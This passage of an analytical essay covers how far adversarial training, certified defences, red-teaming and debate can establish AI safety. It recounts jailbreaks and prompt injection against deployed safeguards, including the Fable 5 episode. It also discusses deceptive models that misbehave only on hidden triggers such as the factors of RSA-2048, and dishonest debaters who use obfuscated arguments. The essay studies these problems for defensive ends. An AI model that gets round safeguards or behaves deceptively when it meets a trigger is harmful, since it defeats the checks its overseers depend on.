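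The training did make attacks take more computing, and looking further ahead made KataGo harder to beat. Wang and colleagues think that with far more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might take too much computing to be practical. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and they hope that training against a large enough collection of attacks would protect against all of them. But finding the attacks is harder, and in their nine rounds it took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them.

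### Redwood's injury filter

An attacker may change each colour value only slightly when attacking an image classifier, and may place only one stone at a time when playing a Go program. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to know if adversarial training could prevent failures on *any* input. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment. A language model added one sentence to short stories, and a second model, the filter, had to reject every sentence in which someone came to harm.

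The team trained the filter on ordinary examples and then on three rounds of attacks. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious sentences that the filter accepted. In the second, a language model paraphrased those sentences. In the third, contractors had a tool that suggested replacement words and highlighted the words that mattered most to the filter.

The team measured how long contractors took to find a failure, rather than relying on a null result. Adversarial training raised the average time from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Attacks took about twice as long, but half an hour of a contractor's time is still very cheap.

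The filter had little room to improve on ordinary examples. With a very cautious setting, it missed only 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences before adversarial training and 2 after all three rounds. This test alone would have shown an evaluator that failures were rare, but not that a contractor could produce one in less than half an hour.

Redwood's researchers later said their first account of the project had been too positive. They had hoped for a filter with no failures that anyone could find, but fell well short. After publication, one of them needed about 40 minutes to write a sentence that unmistakably described a gruesome death, yet the filter rated it as almost certainly harmless. They also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the filter recognising the contractors' style, which would not help against an attacker who wrote differently.

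The team's explanations cover both the search for attacks and the training on them. The search was narrow because contractors kept reusing a few simple tactics they had found, and the team updated the filter only once during the last round. Most of the examples were also borderline cases, so the filter was trained on few of the blatant failures that mattered most. The filter had also barely learned from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks as harmless, although labellers had marked most such examples as injurious.

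The team doesn't regard the project as strong evidence against adversarial training, since a larger model and more frequent updates might have done much better. That seems fair, but the project is stronger evidence that a few rounds of attack won't make a model reliable on unrestricted text.

### Bounds that need no search

A certified defence provides the upper bound that a search cannot. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a simple way to turn any classifier into one with such a bound. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, uses the original classifier to label each copy, and returns the most common label.

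Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability at least p<sub>A</sub>, and every other label has probability at most p<sub>B</sub>. Then no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the answer, where:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>)]

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p<sub>A</sub> = 0.99, p<sub>B</sub> can be at most 0.01. Since Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is −2.326, R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

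The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap, so the classifier's answers on the first limit how its votes can change on the second. In the worst case, the 1% of copies with a different label all lie in the direction the attacker shifts the cloud. After a change of size r, the original label then keeps a share of the votes equal to Φ(2.326 − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. With σ = 0.5, that share is 63% at r = 1 and falls to 50% at r = 1.16.

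No step requires searching for an attack. The tester must estimate p<sub>A</sub> from a sample, but the rule of three is valid here because the tester controls the noise and can draw each copy independently. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and R is about 1.37. This turns a statement about random noise into a guarantee against a deliberate attacker, which 520 clean test prompts could not provide for a chatbot.

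A larger radius is much harder to certify. To certify a radius of 3 with the same noise, the tester would need a p<sub>A</sub> of about 0.999999999, which takes some 3 billion unanimous copies. Doubling the noise reduces this to about 2,200 copies, but noisier pictures are harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos with 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of photos at a radius of 0.5 but only 12% at a radius of 3. Accuracy on unaltered photos was 67% in the first case and 44% in the second.

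A radius of 1 is also small. It allows an attacker to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can extend the bound using the vote shares alone, because for any larger change there is a classifier with the same vote shares that the change would fool. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture or replaces it with another one. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues on certified defences. Such an attack makes changes that people hardly notice but that are larger than the certified radius, so it can succeed without contradicting any theorem.

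The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct, and it applies to one picture at a time. For a chatbot, it is hard even to define what the radius should measure, since an attacker can ask for the same forbidden information in completely different words.

Certified accuracy has improved since 2019. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, cites a method that reached 77.8% on ImageNet for small changes and 54.6% for changes three times as large. The best ordinary classifier at the time labelled 91% of unaltered photos correctly. FAR.AI knew of no effective defence against unrestricted inputs outside toy settings. Its subjective guess was a 35% chance that nobody will ever make AI systems robust enough to prevent catastrophic exploitation.

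*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up in tests against adaptive attacks. But it becomes harder to apply as models grow, it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and protection against one type of attack does not carry over to others. No existing defence for AI systems that handle both images and text is satisfactorily scalable, provable and effective in practice. Adaptive attacks have also broken defences for language models.

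### Inputs that nobody can construct

All these searches look for a specific input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses a case from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano where this cannot work. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number from a factoring contest. The model can easily check the factors, but no adversary can yet find them. Even a very long search would find nothing, and the model would misbehave once somebody published the factors.

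A deceptive model could use many such triggers, including a future date. Hubinger also gives the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. In 2019, no tester could have supplied such a proof or even shown that one existed, whereas RSA-2048 certainly has prime factors.

Christiano's proposal, relaxed adversarial training, allows the adversary to describe an input without constructing it. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" would count as a description, which he calls a pseudo-input. Someone then judges how the model would behave on an input of that kind, and the developers penalise the model if it would behave unacceptably. He sets two conditions:

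- It must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input. This rules out descriptions such as "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", which no model could pass.
- It must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if there is one.

The second condition asks for an optimal adversary again, but with an easier task. Hubinger also takes into account how likely each situation is. If α is a description, he estimates the risk in use as:

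P(unacceptable behaviour) ≈ max<sub>α</sub> [ P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given α) ]

Suppose the model has a 1% chance of ever seeing the factors and, if it does, a 90% chance of misbehaving. An adversary that describes this case would estimate a risk of 0.9%, while one that could use only inputs it had constructed would find nothing. As in Mądry and colleagues' formula, each description gives only a lower bound on the risk, so the estimate is too low if the adversary overlooks the worst one.

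The 90% is also hard to obtain, because no one can run the model on an input they don't have. Hubinger's overseer has to estimate it from the model's internals, so the plan depends on much better tools for interpreting them. He also wants to build the overseer from a more capable version of the model. If the model is deceptive, the overseer may be too, and he treats preventing this as a separate unsolved problem.

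In 2024, Casper and colleagues proposed latent adversarial training, a more practical relative of this idea, as a defence against unforeseen failures. The adversary changes the numbers that the network calculates between input and answer, rather than the input itself. If recognising the factors of RSA-2048 switches on some internal signal, the adversary may be able to switch on that signal directly, without factoring anything. The developers then train the model to behave well despite these changes.

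Tseng and colleagues suggest both relaxed and latent training as ways to find attacks on Go programs with less computation. Both searches are still inexact. An internal change may not correspond to any possible input, and the model then learns to handle a situation that can never arise. Developers also have to limit the size of the changes, because a large enough change would make any model fail. But a real trigger may have a larger effect than the limit allows.

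## What has a clean red-teaming result shown about deployed AI safeguards?

Before releasing a chatbot, a developer usually asks a red team to attack its safeguards. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests and using classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' messages and the model's answers. If the red team finds no serious way past the safeguards, the developer can report a clean result. Stronger attackers have since attacked several systems that had clean results, and whether they succeeded gives some idea of how reliable those results were.

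### Twelve defences that passed their designers' tests

In October 2025, researchers published attacks on twelve recent defences for language models. The defences were designed to stop either jailbreaks or prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers got past all twelve defences, and their attacks worked more than 90% of the time against most of them.

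The designers had typically tried a fixed list of attack prompts, or a search program that used little computing power and ignored how the defence worked. The researchers adapted their attack to counter the defence's design, then used a lot of computing power and human effort to improve the attack. Their search methods were general ones that the designers could have used too. Tramèr and colleagues had broken thirteen defences for image classifiers in much the same way five years earlier, so the designers could have expected such attacks.

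Published red-teaming results are mostly clean, regardless of how many of the defences are sound. Researchers seldom publish a defence that their own test has broken, but they do publish a flawed one if the test misses the flaw.

These were research defences rather than commercial products. A company can combine several safeguards, watch for suspicious accounts and fix a weakness after release, so its product may be harder to attack than any defence in a paper.

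### Two tests of Constitutional Classifiers

The 183 people in Anthropic's test attacked a prototype of a system called Constitutional Classifiers. Its constitution is a list of rules about which content to allow (recipes for mustard, for example) and which to block (recipes for mustard gas). Anthropic had Claude write many examples of both kinds, in several languages and in the style of known jailbreaks, and used them to train classifiers to check users' messages and the model's answers.

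The prototype withstood the test, but it refused too many harmless questions and took a lot of computing power to run. A filter that blocked every message would withstand any red team, so a clean result means less if the system also refuses harmless questions. Anthropic thought the prototype might be impractical to deploy and built a new version. Compared with the unguarded model, the new version raised the refusal rate on users' ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power.

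Anthropic described the new version as about as robust as the prototype. Its evidence was an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, of which 86% worked on the unguarded model and 4.4%, or about 440, still worked on the guarded one. The test did not include people who could study the new version and adapt to it.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a new version of its safeguards online for a week and invited the public to attack it. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people got past the first. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh.

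Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to adjust the technique for some questions and feed in parts of the answer to pass the last one. The remaining two also got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

| | First test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype | New version, with far fewer wrongful refusals |
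| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| People | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten | Eight, all on chemical weapons |
| Prize for a universal jailbreak | Up to $15,000 | None at first, $20,000 from the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

Too much changed between the two tests to tell why the attackers succeeded in the second. The new version may have been weaker, eight questions on one subject may have been easier to get through than ten, or the larger group may have included someone with the right idea. The first result applied only to the prototype, those ten questions and those 183 people, not to the version Anthropic hoped to use.

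It could also have been luck. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at random, at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then e<sup>−3,000/3,700</sup>, or 44%. The two results are therefore compatible with the prototype and the new version being equally hard to break. (One success is a very rough basis for a rate, and real attackers learn as they go, so this is only a guide to how little the two numbers differ.)

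Anthropic would have had another clean result if it had closed the demonstration after five days. Participants had put in about 2,600 hours by then, assuming they spread their effort evenly over the week.

The count of universal jailbreaks also understates what the attackers achieved. Someone who wants to build one particular weapon needs answers only to their own questions, so their technique doesn't have to work on anyone else's. By that standard the demonstration had four successes. Only one of them was a universal jailbreak, and without it a report of "no universal jailbreak" would have been true despite the other three.

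The attackers' task was in some ways easier than a real criminal's. They learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, while a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could work on a fixed target. In normal service, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. The participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions, nearly 900 each on average, and that much suspicious traffic would be hard to hide.

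The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that a rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most people submitted again, and Anthropic regraded the work of the two who had passed seven questions but not the eighth. Without this check, a grading error could have hidden a success.

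### The successor

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a test of Anthropic's improved defences. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that red-teamers had made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. CNAS presents this as the first time Anthropic's method had withstood testing without a universal jailbreak being found, although red-teamers had also found none in the first test, which used the prototype.

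The improved defences may well be stronger, but the clean result adds little support for that. Even if red-teamers still found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in the demonstration, they would find none in 1,700 hours 63% of the time.

Attack tools then improved. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, developed an automated attack that needs no access to a model's internals. CNAS calls it the strongest attack of its kind. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic's January result predates the automated attack, so it is very weak evidence about whether Anthropic's safeguards would stop attackers who have that tool.

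### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use because it is so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The difference is that Fable 5 has classifiers. When they detect a request in a risky field such as cybersecurity, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

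Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, participants attacked an earlier version of the safeguards than the one Anthropic released. If universal jailbreaks were found at the same rate as in the demonstration, there would be a 76% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. Even if the prototype, the successor and Fable 5 had all been as breakable as the demonstration version, there would have been a 21% chance that all three tests found no universal jailbreak.

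One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them. UK AISI then tested the launch version and, within a few hours, developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to tasks in which the model takes several steps with software tools, but it did not get Fable 5 to complete a long malicious task from start to finish.

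Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak. The institute cautioned that its results were interim, and that the time it spent could not be used to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task. Still, few people would have predicted from the bounty result alone, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, that a skilled team would get this far against the final version in about two days.

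Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a report on its pre-release tests, describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That is a fair summary if "breaking" means finding a universal jailbreak for long tasks. It seems too strong for single questions, since the institute needed only a few hours to break the safeguards there.

### The Amazon report and the export order

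Within days of the release, US officials heard that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. CNAS mentions similar reports from several other companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

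The government said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak. Anthropic described the same finding as a potential jailbreak that was narrow and not universal, and said at first that it had received only verbal evidence. CNAS writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse in the meantime. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes White House adviser David Sacks, who hoped that Anthropic would fix the safety issue and Fable 5 would then return to general release.

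Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and that, in one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

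Anthropic had already made this case to officials in June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read the Amazon report because Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. Moussouris and other security experts signed an open letter asking the Secretary of Commerce to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them.

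Whether Amazon had found a flaw depends on the safety claim:

- If the claim was that no universal jailbreak exists, the report did not refute it, since the technique unlocked only one type of behaviour.
- If the claim was that Fable 5 always blocks what its classifiers are supposed to block, a single success was enough to refute it.
- If the claim was that Fable 5 gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, Anthropic's tests with weaker models are the right evidence, and they support the claim for the outputs in the report.

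Anthropic relied mainly on the claim about what attackers could get elsewhere. That claim is the most useful for judging harm, but Anthropic's tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had happened to extract. A technique that extracts an easy vulnerability from a very capable model might also extract a hard one. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but this is another null result, and its strength depends on how hard people tried to take the technique further.

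Knowing in advance what counted as a failure would also have helped. Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block only after the model returned. It classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk and does not aim to block all of it, which is consistent with its defence of most of what Amazon saw. But it classes developing exploits as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block, so the one piece of exploit code is harder to dismiss, even if other models could easily have written it.

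Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests showed could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the fix did more to restore the rule than to keep information from attackers. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

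The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes the jailbreak as addressed. Four days before the controls ended, CNAS thought that the jailbreak's severity was still unresolved and that the government needed a standing process to reproduce and assess jailbreak reports.

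### Claims of a bigger break

An AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though expert researchers were still looking. The company also expected people to find more jailbreaks of varying severity, and thought it was probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

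In an independent study from the same month, Franco (2026), who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used automated tools to attack Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, making hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful requests. Because automated graders often mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, a panel of three other models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. According to the abstract of *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

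Franco concludes that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This is consistent with Anthropic's statement, because Franco counted individual harmful requests that got through, while Anthropic was referring to one reusable technique that would unlock a wide range of them. A reader who saw only one of the two statements could easily misjudge how safe Fable 5 was.

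Both the claim and the system have changed since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This is a weaker claim than the one from June, because critical is the top level of a severity scale Anthropic proposed after the Amazon episode, and a universal jailbreak that took rare skill to find and use might fall below it.

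Fable 5.1 also lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. In June, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 after learning that researchers had got it to do this. If the researchers repeated their request with Fable 5.1, most of the output would be something any user is allowed to get.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on 7 August that the system would hand about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model, to stop blocking harmless questions about symptoms or lab results. But a filter that lets more questions through may also let more attacks through, so anyone who relies on a clean biology test from June or July needs some evidence that the looser filter would also pass it.

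### What a break costs

How long a system withstood attack is more informative than whether it did. In December 2025, Davies reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Computer Weekly reports the same trend in UK AISI's testing, where the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models.

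The time needed to break safeguards also varies within a single system. Davies's team needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Developers concentrate their defences where they expect the worst harm, so a clean result in biology is weak evidence about the rest of a model's safeguards. Models whose files anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

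FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model in its July 2026 leaderboard, which put the cost of a universal jailbreak at more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The toolkit found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and finding one cost less than $300, or $24 for Grok 4.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The null results for the two stronger models therefore can't be explained by the toolkit never working. The bounties for Constitutional Classifiers and Fable 5 had no second system on which the same people could show what they were able to break.

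The toolkit is still a limited adversary. Some of its components came from public forums and took about fifteen minutes to find with a search engine, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions that FAR.AI held some attacks back. UK AISI took a few hours to develop its first jailbreak for Fable 5. At the $125 an hour that Schneier assumed for a cryptanalyst, five people working for five hours would cost about $3,100. This suggests that experts could develop a jailbreak for much less than $14,000, although UK AISI's jailbreak might not have met FAR.AI's definition of universal, and Anthropic had added a classifier by the time the leaderboard came out.

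FAR.AI's main worry is that attackers can choose their target. Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 instead. For any task that both models can do, Fable 5's strong safeguards provide little protection while Grok 4.5's cost $58 to break. Fable 5's safeguards matter most for tasks that only it can do, which is why Anthropic and the government argued about whether Amazon's researchers had reached abilities unique to Mythos-class models.

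### When the model is more capable than its attackers

All these results depend on how good the attackers were. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how attack success depends on the difference in ability between attacker and target. It used language models for both roles because a model's general ability is far easier to test than a person's.

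1. They removed the safety training from 22 openly available models, so that these would not refuse to attack.
2. They had them attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker used four methods that imitate human red-teamers, revising its prompts in the light of the target's replies.
3. A separate model judged the answers to 50 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and each pairing received the score of its best method.
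4. They compared the success rates with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam in academic and professional subjects.

Better models were better attackers, and the relationship was nearly linear. The strongest attacker's exam score was about 62%. Success against a target fell gradually as the target's score approached that level, then rapidly above it. Attackers' scores in social sciences predicted their attacking ability better than their scores in science and engineering did, which suggests that persuasion is a large part of this kind of attack.

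For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve of the form:

ln[s ÷ (1 − s)] = a + b × gap

Here s is the success rate, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. The gap is the attacker's exam score minus the target's, after converting both scores the same way as s. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so moving from 95% to 99% counts for more than moving from 60% to 64%.

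To forecast how well people will do, they treated a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed score of 89.8%. As an illustration, take a = 0 and b = 1 (the fitted values differ from target to target):

| Target's exam score | Human attacker's success rate |
|---|---|
| 62% | 84% |
| 89.8% | 50% |
| 95% | 32% |
| 99% | 8% |

Suppose that a human red team tries ten requests and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Against the target that scores 62%, the team is practically certain to succeed at least once. Against the target that scores 99%, it has a 43% chance of finding nothing. An attacker as able as that target would have a 50% chance of success on each request, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on all ten. The human team's clean result would therefore be reasonable evidence that people struggle to break the model, but very poor evidence that another AI model would.

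Human attackers' failure to break a system would reflect real safety if people were the only attackers, but criminals can use AI models too. Panfilov and colleagues point out that openly available models keep improving, which puts systems already in use at greater risk.

It is less clear how far the curve applies to commercial products. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, apparently because of heavy safety training, and the researchers left them out when fitting the trend across targets. Davies found that a model's ability explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097), and credits the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. FAR.AI's leaderboard fits that explanation better than it fits the curve, since two of its four leading models were broken for under $300. Ability seems to matter a great deal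 when models have had similar safety training and no extra filters, but much less when one company has built strong classifiers and another has not.

Human red teams also change over time. The most capable target in Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, measured by exam score, was OpenAI's o3. GPT-5.5 came out a year later, and UK AISI still broke it in six hours, after developing a better automated attack. Human red-teamers often miss strange-looking inputs that a program can discover, while automated searches don't find some techniques that people have invented. A red team that uses both should therefore miss less than one that uses either alone. It can also narrow the gap in ability between itself and its target by having an unguarded copy of the new model attack the guarded one.

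## Does an answer that no opponent could refute in a debate deserve belief?

Red teams look for ways to make a model misbehave, but an adversary can also test a single answer. If nobody can check an AI system's answer unaided, developers can ask an equally capable model to attack the answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models this way in *AI safety via debate*. Two models argue over a question, a judge (a person or a weaker model) decides who won, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

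"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing over where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska, the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This continues until one debater thinks nothing it could add would change the judge's mind, and gives up.

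The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. If both debaters are good enough, these omissions don't matter, because a debater with a better argument would have used it. The judge therefore treats a debater's failure to object as evidence that no good objection exists.

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

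### Narrowing a dispute to one number

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how a debate can settle a question that is far too big for the judge to answer alone. A judge can quickly check whether one number is prime, but can't check every number below a trillion.

Suppose one debater, the proponent, claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

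1. The proponent has to divide its count between the two halves of the range. It says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15.
2. The opponent challenges the count for 8 to 15. The proponent divides it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
3. The opponent challenges 12 to 15. The proponent says there is one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15.
4. The opponent challenges 14 and 15. The proponent says that 14 is not prime and 15 is.
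5. The opponent challenges 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and declares the opponent the winner.

The judge only had to do some addition and check one number. Two correct halves can't add up to a wrong total, so a proponent who lies about the total must lie about at least one of the halves. Each challenge halves the range, so 40 challenges are enough for a trillion numbers. An honest proponent can't lose, because every count it gives is correct.

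But at every stage, the opponent has to know which half is wrong. If it could only guess, its chance of reaching the false step would be 1 in 16 in this example, and about 1 in a trillion with a trillion numbers.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how much debate could add to a judge's abilities. Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues modeled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, the same standard of efficiency that cryptographers use for attackers.

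| What the judge sees | When the answer is yes | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | The judge's own check says yes | P |
| The question and one statement x | Some x passes the check | NP |
| A statement x and a reply y | Some x passes the check whatever y is | Σ<sub>2</sub>P |
| A long series of statements and replies | The proponent has a good answer to every reply, at every stage | PSPACE |

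PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time. One such question is which player would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both played perfectly. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew how to write any PSPACE question as a series of alternating moves like those in the last row, so the debaters only have to play those moves.

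The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so an opponent's failure to refute an answer proves that the answer is right. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### False arguments that nobody can fault

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers fixed several problems by changing the rules. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate continued.

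Researchers studying debate could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose faulty step neither debater can feasibly locate. For example, the debaters might discuss whether RSA-2048, the 2,048-bit number from the factoring contest, has any prime factors smaller than itself. A quick test shows that it does, without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can still pick a number X and argue that there is no such factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably tell which without being able to factor RSA-2048. Dividing the range further doesn't help, because the same problem returns at every stage.

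Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and if it is false, exactly one step is wrong and neither debater can tell which. The opponent challenges a step at random and the judge checks it, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the error if there is one. If the judge initially thought there was a 50% chance that the argument was false, a challenge that finds no error lowers that to 49.97%. To lower the odds tenfold, the judge would have to check 900 steps, so the debate would save little work over checking the whole argument.

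The opponent in this example is honest, capable and trying hard, and it knows that the conclusion is false. Yet its failure to point to an error is almost no evidence for the argument, because it would almost certainly have failed whether or not the argument was sound.

An honest opponent who can't find the flaw in a long argument can still say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a correct argument with 1,000 steps. If judges ignore such vague objections, obfuscated arguments win, and if they accept them, a dishonest opponent can defeat any long argument, even a correct one.

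A judge could escape this dilemma by learning which errors are hard to find. Barnes and Christiano think this might work for RSA-2048. The judge could learn that errors in a claim about factors are very hard to find, while an error in the proof of the quick test would be much easier to find. The opponent's failure to find an error in the proof would then be stronger evidence that there is none. The judge would in effect be estimating the opponent's detection power separately for each argument.

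Barnes and Christiano saw no such difference for the physics questions. They believe that people can construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied, and the honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of the honest arguments already had about 30 parts with less than half of the argument written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single part to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable.

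They conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. The argument must be either short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. Suppose the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument holds unless at least 100 steps are wrong. If the conclusion is false, 29 random checks have a better than 95% chance of finding a wrong step, close to the 30 checks given by the rule of three.

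An argument may not need an opponent if its result would survive a small share of wrong human judgements. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and they design methods for questioning a single model instead. For one of these methods, the number of human checks depends on how large a share of wrong judgements the result can tolerate, not on the length of the computation. No such method can cover every case, because if the result depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all.

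### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscated arguments by making the proponent write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge:

1. The proponent writes out every step.
2. The opponent reads them all and names one that it thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

In a 1,000-step argument, the opponent examines every step and finds the false one, provided it can predict how a person would judge each step. A dishonest proponent can't simply assert a broad claim such as "there is no factor below X", because it has to spell out the supporting steps.

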